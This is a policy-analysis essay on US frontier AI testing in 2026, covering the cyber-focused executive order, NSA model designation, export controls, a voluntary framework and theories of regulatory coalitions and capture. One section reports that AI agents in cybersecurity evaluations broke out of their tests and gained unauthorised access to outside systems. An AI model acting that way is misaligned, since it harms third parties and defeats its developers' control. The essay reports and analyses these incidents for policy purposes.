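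Parts of the government wanted to use the model. Platformer reported in May that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and that some officials were trying to give more agencies access. Other officials were working to phase out Anthropic's models within six months. In the same week, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal government review of new models, and CAISI announced its early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

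Platformer attributes the reversal to Mythos. The column's writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to look for other support, and the June order provides some. The order's testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, the area in which Mythos stood out. If officials had come to share the safety researchers' wider concerns, they would probably have included biological weapons or loss of human control.

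Politics may have made the change easier. Data centres were unpopular with many of Trump's supporters, and David Sacks, who had mocked fears about AI, had recently left as AI czar. These explanations are weaker on their own because neither accounts for the focus on hacking.

Sacks still had influence after he left. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a scaled-back version in private.

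### How Executive Order 14409 works

Much of the order is about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting federal networks, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The testing provisions, in the third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a testing system. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

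The agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order does not define the threshold.

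Biden's order had used a published computing threshold, so companies could determine themselves whether the order applied to them. A benchmark is a better measure of danger, because a model can become good at hacking without a very large training run. But a classified threshold is harder to plan for, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it to every company in the same way.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and officials can choose those partners together, and they might include operators of critical infrastructure. The partners could then use the model to strengthen their systems before attackers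 have anything similar.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the access period as the 30 days before public release. The order sets it as the 30 days before release to trusted partners, which would normally come earlier than public release. A company that gave access to both the government and trusted partners might therefore have to plan for more than 30 days between offering a model to the government and releasing it to the public.

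None of this is compulsory. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies remained free to release powerful models. The White House said the order worked "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to Biden's top-down approach. The contrast is fair for Biden's reporting duty, but the 2024 testing agreements were also voluntary.

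The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several weaknesses in the framework. It could miss important models if a major developer stays out or officials define the threshold too narrowly, and the access period may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Federal systems would hold sensitive details about participating companies' models, which could attract attackers.

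### Who checks the National Security Agency?

Under the order, the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process who could catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same president, and the order does not require them to agree.

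The NSA also has an interest in the result. It gathers intelligence by getting into foreign computer systems, so a model that would be dangerous if others used it may be useful to the agency. Its staff may still judge models accurately, but this interest is a reason to want a second opinion, particularly because the public will not see the NSA's assessment.

The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the government, assess the evaluation standards. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they have long-standing contracts with the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Involving them would also take up part of a short access period, though the federation considers this manageable.

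The federation's second proposal, that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, is easier to carry out. The federation wants these criteria because the order sets none. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and a company that officials leave out has no rule to appeal to.

### Export controls and the summer releases

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the framework was in place, the administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns about them with the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). The concern was that people could jailbreak the models. As a result of the controls, Anthropic had to suspend access to a leading product.

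Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to roughly 20 partners that officials had approved. The Next Web describes this as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. On 26 June the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, but kept Fable 5 blocked and did not explain why.

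Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that by July OpenAI and Anthropic had both received a favourable signal from officials before releasing their latest models widely. Sam Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. This may be legally correct, because Trump's order had ruled out licensing. But a company that had just watched a competitor lose access to its market would probably have treated official displeasure as a refusal.

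Others in the industry were less positive, though often only anonymously. One senior executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime". An adviser to several frontier developers said companies were afraid to ask the White House for clarity in case it retaliated. Altman's public praise is weak evidence of what developers thought, because criticism could have led to retaliation.

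Part of the trouble was that the government and the companies had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials stepped in. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls. Biden's order had required developers to report whether testers could defeat their safeguards. Continued reporting would have given officials more cases to compare with Anthropic's, though it would not have settled how much risk was acceptable.

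The June measures also made joining a voluntary programme less of a free choice, since a developer has a strong reason to join if the likely alternative is an export ban. Developers also had a reason to say less about their models' weaknesses, because an outside report of a weakness had led to the controls on Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers consider how the treatment of Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

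### The unpublished August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and reports that talks on the next steps were under way. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document or the measures it would use, and gave no date for the first tests.

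Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the test questions became public, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of what officials fear could help attackers. But publishing how long a review takes, who can become a trusted partner and how a company can dispute a decision would reveal little about hacking. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework replaced the improvised negotiations of June or moved them into a classified process.

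### When companies' agents reached outside systems

The framework appeared just after AI agents had broken into real computer systems in a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer gives a model hacking tasks to find out how capable it is. Such tests are safe only if the agent cannot reach systems outside the test.

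These incidents became public after Trump had signed the order, so they cannot have caused it. They had more influence on later policy. October's federal guidance on agents that misbehave during training or testing addressed this type of failure, and the White House's new task force was instructed to review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches.

The incidents also exposed two gaps in the June order. Its 30-day access period comes shortly before a company releases a model to partners, which would have been too late because these agents caused harm during the companies' own tests. The order's benchmarks also measure how well a model can hack, but not whether it will attack a system without being told to, which safety researchers had worried about for years.

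### The companies ask for rules

Companies had begun asking for formal rules before the incidents. In June, Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework and wanted Washington to put it into an executive order or a law. He complained about unpredictability. With a clear procedure, a company would know when it could release a product, even if the procedure did little to make the product safer.

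By September the requests were more about safety. AI company employees issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advanced, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

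The first proposal was the easiest because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind a competitor. Coordinating the pace of development is harder for companies to do by themselves, because they would need to trust one another's reports and an agreement between competitors to slow down could raise antitrust problems. Both difficulties are reasons to involve the government, but Trump argued that strict oversight would help China.

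The companies continued without a federal law, though senators were calling for action on AI in late November. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluation by early December. By then Amodei had published a second essay listing five parts he thought AI legislation should contain.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

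Trump chose another set of promises, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No law enforces the accord. The companies promised to police themselves, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

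The accord has no more legal force than the voluntary commitments of 2023. It focuses on who should supervise a company, both inside and outside it, whereas the 2023 commitments named particular dangers to look for. An independent auditor could be more useful than a promise of red-teaming if the auditor has enough access and can publish its findings. xAI, which did not join the 2023 commitments, signed the accord.

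Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority.

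Clayton had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play, making the report due around the start of February 2027. His group would also review how agencies hear about breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and suggest better responses under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This could bring back compulsory reporting, because the administration still had the power Biden had used to require it.

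The task force's first aim is to keep America ahead. In Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Clayton argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because the leading country can deal better with threats from its adversaries. This is a reasonable argument about hostile governments, but a larger lead over China would not have kept American companies' agents out of other companies' systems in the summer, when the developers lost control of them during their own tests.

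The choice of leaders points the same way. They come from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and personnel. None is from the Commerce Department, whose staff had tested frontier models for longer than those of any other civilian office. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. Ferguson's presence could lead the group to consider consumer harms that the June order did not cover. Trump also asked the group to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies.

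Cooperation on cybersecurity continued through the autumn. By early December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office had issued a joint statement about recent advances in breaking codes and defeating computer security. Thezvi reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. Anthropic could work with federal security agencies on a common threat while the Defense Department was still free to exclude its products.

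### How the new arrangements differ from the old

| Feature | 2023–24 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary testing agreements, plus a mandatory reporting duty under Biden's order | Voluntary testing under EO 14409, alongside export controls on Anthropic's models |
| Risks covered | Tests of biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards; the reporting duty also covered self-replication | Cyber capabilities under the order; CAISI's work on other risks is separate |
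| Lead agency | The AI Safety Institute, within NIST | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA director designating models |
| Access before release | No fixed period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publicity | Technical results two to four weeks after release | Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework |
| Outside researchers | A consortium of about 280 members; tests that used public benchmarks | No formal role in the tests; officials may share assessments with researchers "as appropriate" |

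CAISI already had agreements with five developers before the June order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooks these when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The firm's claim that the order created "significant institutional architecture" is better supported. The order put the NSA, which had only lent specialists in 2024, among the agencies in charge, and it allowed testers up to 30 days with a model.

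The strongest evidence that the new system is more serious is that the government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had not done in 2024. The clearinghouse and trusted partners also gave officials a practical way to act on a worrying test result. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Skadden, another law firm, advised developers to consider the government's access period when planning releases, and thought the voluntary framework could become the basis for stronger oversight.

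The framework covers only models with strong hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came from pressure outside the framework, so they show that officials were willing to intervene but are poor evidence that the testing system worked.

Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on technology under Biden, argued that the administration overreacted because it had earlier dismissed the risks. He told Politico that officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts, so their decisions were "opaque, almost vibes-based". He described the June restrictions as a near-total moratorium on new releases and considered them far more damaging to companies than anything Biden had planned.

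Khan has an obvious reason to defend the policies of the administration he served, and some of his claims go too far. OpenAI and Anthropic released their models widely within weeks, so the moratorium was brief. CAISI had also been testing models throughout the period when Khan says nobody prepared. The government's mistake was perhaps less excusable than he suggests, because it had an office with relevant experience but gave the classified work to others.

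People with different loyalties support his main criticism. Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan as a Trump official and was about to join OpenAI, considered the administration's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought it was probably overreacting. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute blamed the government's failure to recruit and keep technical experts, and said it had sidelined and underfunded both CISA and CAISI. He noted that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government.

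CAISI's budget supports the same criticism. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do the work the Action Plan had given it. In July, Axios put its operating budget at $15 million, which is higher than the Associated Press's figure but less than a fifth of IFP's estimate.

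## Which account of the coalition fits what happened?

Five established theories of why experts, companies and officials cooperate on policy suit the coalition of 2023 and 2024. Each implies something different about how a change of government should affect such a coalition. None of their originators wrote about frontier AI, so one has to infer each theory's prediction. Because the events have already happened, these predictions are easier to fit to the record than real forecasts would be.

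No single account fits everything. Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" best explains which parts of the system survived 2025. The restrictions the government put on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are hard to explain with any theory that gives companies or outside experts the leading role.

### Experts and the institutions they help to build

Haas (1992) set out the theory of epistemic communities in his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*. He argued that the way specialists describe a technical problem can change what a government thinks its interests are. Members of an epistemic community share standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid. Their influence lasts mainly through institutions they help create.

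If safety researchers formed such a community, we would expect a new government to keep consulting them while it was uncertain about AI, and the testing office to preserve their ideas even under leaders who disliked them. The theory would be in doubt if officials were alarmed by a model they did not understand and still did not consult these experts.

The safety researchers' ideas lasted longer than their influence. The renamed office continued to test models for hacking and biological skills, and the AI Action Plan recommended research on interpretability and control. But when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the White House in spring 2026, Trump put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the new tests. The National Security Agency's staff are specialists too, but they belong to a different profession and don't necessarily share the safety researchers' aims.

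Adler (1992) studied an older case, the American arms control experts whose ideas became a basis for negotiating limits on missile defences with the Soviet Union. He found that they were really several factions with common rivals, and that politicians selected some of their ideas, which then spread. Trump's officials were similarly selective when they kept tests for weapons risks and dropped work on bias. This version of the theory is more realistic but predicts less, because it leaves open which ideas politicians will choose.

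Sheila Jasanoff's idea of co-production is even harder to test. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she presented it as a way of interpreting events and did not claim it had the predictive power of a full theory. It still implies that when a government gives an institution a new purpose, the knowledge the institution produces should change. An office that got a new purpose but kept measuring the same things in the same way would be evidence against the idea.

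The testing office's record partly fits this account. After Lutnick told it to look for foreign influence, its staff added a political test of Chinese models. The office changed more in 2026, when an agency that breaks into foreign computers began helping to set the tests, which covered only hacking and were classified. But the office's older tests of hacking and safeguards continued with little visible change after 2025, so the new purpose mainly affected what officials added. Co-production also gives no reason to expect that Biden's order would be revoked, let alone when.

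### Shared beliefs and shared profits

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s. He argued that officials, interest groups and researchers form coalitions around shared "policy core" beliefs, such as how far the state should control an industry. They hold these beliefs for a decade or more, but compromise more easily on secondary matters, such as the details of a rule. He expected the core of a government programme to change only after an outside shock, such as an election that brings the coalition's opponents to power.

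On this account, Trump's election could change federal policy, but the companies and safety researchers would remain allies. They had begun to separate before the election, when they took opposite sides on SB 1047 in 2024, and a year later OpenAI was serving subpoenas on safety groups. The partners of 2023 and 2024 were therefore not one advocacy coalition in Sabatier's sense.

The framework fits events better if there were two coalitions, one that wanted binding duties for developers and one that preferred voluntary arrangements. Most participants in the fight over SB 1047 took similar sides on the moratorium the next year. Trump's June 2026 order also fits this division. His officials accepted testing, which they had shown little interest in expanding, but the order ruled out a mandatory licence. They compromised on the method and kept their belief that government should not control releases,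 at least until they restricted new models later that month.

The framework risks circular reasoning, because an observer can call any belief that lasts "core" and any belief that changes "secondary". OpenAI is a useful check, because support for binding federal rules looks like a core belief, yet the company changed its public position on them twice between 2023 and 2026. Sabatier also meant the framework for periods of a decade or more, but the coalition was less than two years old when Trump took office.

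Yandle's theory relies less on belief. Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, took its name from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) argued that businesses often want regulation that helps them, rather than relief from regulation. London's weavers, for example, got a standard for cloth into Magna Carta. Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when two very different groups demand it, according to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

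The parts of the 2023–24 system that had both moral and commercial supporters should therefore have survived the change of government, and the others should have been vulnerable. What happened in 2025 fits this well. Anthropic, OpenAI and safety researchers all wanted a federal testing office, and the office survived. Safety advocates supported the reporting duty, but no leading developer publicly defended it, and it ended.

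However, support from both groups was not always enough. In October 2024, companies and safety groups jointly asked Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, but Congress did not. Anthropic and several safety-minded policy fellows favoured strict chip controls, but the administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 to China. Nvidia had a much larger commercial interest on the other side. The theory can accommodate this only if it can weigh one company's interest against another's. Yandle himself called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

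*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by a former federal official, later added to the theory. It finds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically between administrations. Biden's officials responded to arguments about safety and Trump's to arguments about national security, but either argument could justify testing whether AI models help with biological weapons. A group that stopped talking about safety could therefore still get some of what it wanted.

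The roles of bootlegger and Baptist are harder to assign for AI than for alcohol. R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, but Anthropic makes their moral arguments and also sells models, so it fits both roles. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* objects that Yandle's 1983 article leaves out voters. This omission matters little for the testing office, which was never a popular cause, but more for the 2026 elections, in which anger about data centres helped candidates who wanted to restrain the industry.

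### Did the industry capture the government?

Theories of regulatory capture treat companies as the main actors. George Stigler argued in 1971, in a classic statement quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In the usual example, large companies support strict licensing because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. More recent scholars also count it as capture when an industry obtains weak rules or none.

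The classic version implies that the largest developers should have defended Biden's order, since it might have become a barrier to newcomers, but none did so publicly. The newer version implies that a government under industry influence would end requirements, keep voluntary services that companies found useful, and avoid placing heavy burdens on them. This fits 2025 fairly well, when Trump ended the reporting requirement, kept the testing office and tried to weaken state AI laws.

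But a match of this kind is weak evidence of capture. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured the regulator. Proving capture would require showing that officials would have chosen differently without the companies' influence.

Capture theory explains the events of 2026 less well. A government that served frontier developers in general would probably not have restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some companies may still have influenced particular decisions, as Amazon's complaint about Anthropic's models suggests.

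### What researchers found when they looked for capture in AI policy

The most useful study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates the change of government. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics or researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with European and British experts. No one invited worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose models.

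They defined capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think this had already happened in the United States, but many worried about how much influence companies had. They mostly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of these thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

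| Channel of industry influence | Interviews in which experts called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Control over what information officials get | 9 |
| Executives' and engineers' status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

These numbers count the interviews in which each channel came up, but don't measure how well it worked. The interviewers also showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. Many of the experts came from institutions that compete with companies for officials' attention, so they had a reason to notice corporate influence. The experts also suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and it is hard to say when a policy has harmed the public interest without agreement on what that interest is.

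Even so, the interviews have an advantage over later studies, because the experts could not know what would happen in 2025. Their main fear was close to what Republicans in Congress then tried to do, which was to ban most state AI laws without passing federal ones. One interviewee pointed to Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund candidates who opposed "misguided" regulation. The firm's founders later became two of the main donors to Leading the Future.

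In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make a more specific argument about safety research. They adapt the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between technologies that help companies avoid existing law and efforts to change future law, and they place AI safety tests in the second group. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to trigger the companies' own safety measures but too immature to be the basis for strict legislation. More research then makes voluntary promises look more credible while legislation is delayed.

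Their clearest example is Amodei's letter on SB 1047, in which he wrote that the science of testing was young and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also think that government institutes can end up reassuring the public about a private safety system instead of checking it. Both scholars are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which signed the October 2024 letter supporting the American institute. The criticism therefore did not come only from opponents of the safety movement.

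The exchange OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025 supports the argument, because it would have replaced state regulation with voluntary federal testing. California's SB 53 is a counterexample. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which some of them had begun to do voluntarily. A company's own promises can therefore become the basis of a law as well as a reason to postpone one. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety tests are ineffective. Their paper shows how companies can use the tests to prevent legislation, but it is weaker on how often this has happened.

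Other researchers worry that regulation will be too strong for small companies. *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (Metcalf, 2025), as summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that safety rules are especially open to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few companies dominate. Those companies could use the rules to enrich themselves and shut out smaller developers, and Metcalf finds existing proposals to prevent this inadequate.

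Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry about future licensing, but it describes the recent record poorly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Most of the large developers fought SB 1047, and SB 53 spares smaller companies. The danger of capture can also be used to argue for having no new rules, as Dickinson does. Wei and colleagues therefore question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from companies that would benefit.

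Other critics consider the cooperation itself a form of capture. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the 2024 testing agreements as a sign that industry had persuaded the government to regulate under industry's guidance. That overstates the agreements, since they gave the US AI Safety Institute no regulatory power, and security and health agencies supplied some of the testers. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that effective governance must confront capitalist interests rather than accommodate them. From that position, almost any agreement with a company looks like capture, and little evidence could count against the charge.

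Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Companies and officials most often justified these methods by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, complaining of red tape or appealing to the national interest. The same arguments were also common in the Action Plan debate. But the articles covered negotiations over the EU's AI Act and summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which led the study. They therefore provide little evidence about American domestic decisions. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not measure how far capture had gone.

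### Did Trump simply reverse Biden's policy?

A much simpler explanation is that new presidents undo their predecessors' work. Biden revoked several of Trump's orders on his first day in 2021, and Trump did the same to Biden's four years later. If this is all that happened, we would expect Trump to have removed policies associated with Biden, with little regard for what they did, and replaced some of them with similar policies of his own.

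There is good evidence for this. Trump revoked the AI order along with many others, in a document that gave no reason specific to AI. Tran and colleagues describe a parallel case in science policy. Trump's administration withdrew a 2021 Biden memorandum on basing decisions on evidence, then issued its own order on "gold standard science", which also treated evidence as the foundation of policy. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points out that two budget office memoranda on AI issued under Trump used language similar to Biden-era policies on high-risk uses.

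The word "safety" had also become partisan. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he regarded as censorship under Biden. If some Republicans took the word as code for left-wing social policy, that would help explain why Lutnick removed it from the office's name but kept most of the tests.

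Partisan reversal explains the date and manner of the revocation better than any theory of the coalition. But presidents choose whether to reverse their predecessors' policies, and Biden had left Trump's first-term executive orders on AI in force. Trump did not close the AI Safety Institute, although it was entirely a Biden creation. Disagreements also did not always follow party lines. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed a major AI law in 2024 and supported a federal moratorium on state laws a year later. Of nine state transparency bills that the German Marshall Fund examined, Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

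The explanation also covers only what the government did. It cannot account for the split between companies and safety groups over SB 1047, which happened under Biden, or for the Trump administration's reversal of its own position in 2026.

### Were other democracies retreating too?

Perhaps the American coalition broke up because democracies in general were losing interest in AI safety. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) dates this change to 2022, when he thinks many policymakers began to believe that removing safety rules would help them win a technological race. If this loss of interest was the main cause, other democracies should have changed course before Trump could influence them.

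The record of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, does not support such an early date. In 2023 its members agreed on a code of conduct in which they asked developers to test for biological threats and self-replication. In 2024 they invited Pope Francis to their summit, where he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and they still discussed risks in several documents that year. The clear break came in June 2025 with a statement on AI and prosperity. The word "safety" did not appear in it, and the few concerns it included were mainly about power grids and people missing out on the technology.

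By then Trump was one of the seven leaders, and G7 statements need every member's agreement, so the text is weak evidence of what the other six wanted. The earlier caution had come partly from Washington. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the G7's code was "built heavily upon" the commitments companies had made at the White House. American policy may have influenced both the group's earlier use of safety language and its later decline.

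Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick announced the American change, so it was not copying the American name. The institute also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain could still have been responding to Trump's government, because the change came shortly after the Paris summit, where Vance criticised AI safety and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration.

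Vance's speech cannot have caused the European Union's decision to withdraw a proposed law on AI liability, though the new administration's general attitude might have contributed. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, found it troubling that the decision came so soon after the speech. But the European Commission announced the decision in its work programme on 11 February, the same day that Vance spoke, so officials must have prepared it earlier.

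France provides the best evidence of an independent change. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, a year before Trump's election. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI start-up. Cédric O, a former digital minister with ties to the company, had warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Industry therefore had some influence on the retreat abroad, and governments in several countries may have changed course partly to protect a domestic company.

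The retreat also affected language more than testing. Kraus found that several national institutes were still testing models together in 2025. The United States stayed in their international network, which removed "safety" from its name. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute that a Conservative prime minister had founded, and that institute had much more money than the American one. Governments elsewhere had clearly become more interested in the benefits of AI, but that did not force the US government to end mandatory reporting or to fund its testers so poorly.

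### Where the explanations diverge

The table shows how well the five accounts and the two simpler explanations fit four events. "Mixed" means that only part of the event fits.

| Explanation | Reporting duty ends, January 2025 | Testing office survives under a new name, June 2025 | Companies and safety groups split, 2024–25 | Cyber tests and restrictions on new models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
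| Epistemic community | Counts against | Fits | No prediction | Mixed |
| Co-production | No prediction | Mixed | No prediction | Fits |
| Advocacy coalitions | Fits | Fits | Counts against one coalition, fits two | Mixed |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Fits | Fits | Fits | Mixed |
| Capture (newer version) | Fits | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
| Partisan reversal | Fits | Mixed | No prediction | Counts against |
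| Retreat among democracies | Fits | Fits | No prediction | Counts against |

Most of the explanations fit the events of 2025, so that year does little to help us choose between them. The events of 2026 are more informative, because a government that had promised to leave the industry alone chose to restrict it. This weakens the idea that the administration was only undoing Biden's policies or serving AI companies.

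The events of that year support co-production most, because a new group of agencies brought a new kind of secret knowledge about a single danger. But co-production makes such loose predictions that this match should count for less. Yandle's theory explains why testing returned as a voluntary security programme that developers could accept. It explains the export controls less well, since no developer is known to have requested them for its own models. Epistemic community theory can explain where the idea of testing models before release came from, but not why the people who had worked on it longest had such a small role.

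The theories also give too little weight to the government's own interests. The National Security Agency was using Mythos while other officials worried about who else might get it. A government can want to have a capability and keep it from others without being persuaded by any company or research community. Haas comes closest to covering this, but his theory is mainly about governments that need experts to identify their interests.

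One case cannot show which account is right, because too much changed at once. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States changed its president, China produced stronger models, OpenAI became a much larger business and AI systems became far better at hacking. Any of these changes could have altered the coalition on its own. The same decision can also support more than one theory. The testing office's survival, for example, fits both the theory that experts built a lasting institution and the theory that companies kept a service they liked.

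*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticised research on epistemic communities for concentrating on scientists and on single cases. Comparing the American case with Britain would help, since the British institute also went through a change of governing party but had far more money. If the British institute kept more of its original agenda, that would suggest that budgets and staff mattered. If it narrowed its work in the same way as the American office, pressures common to both countries would be a better explanation than anything particular to the American coalition.
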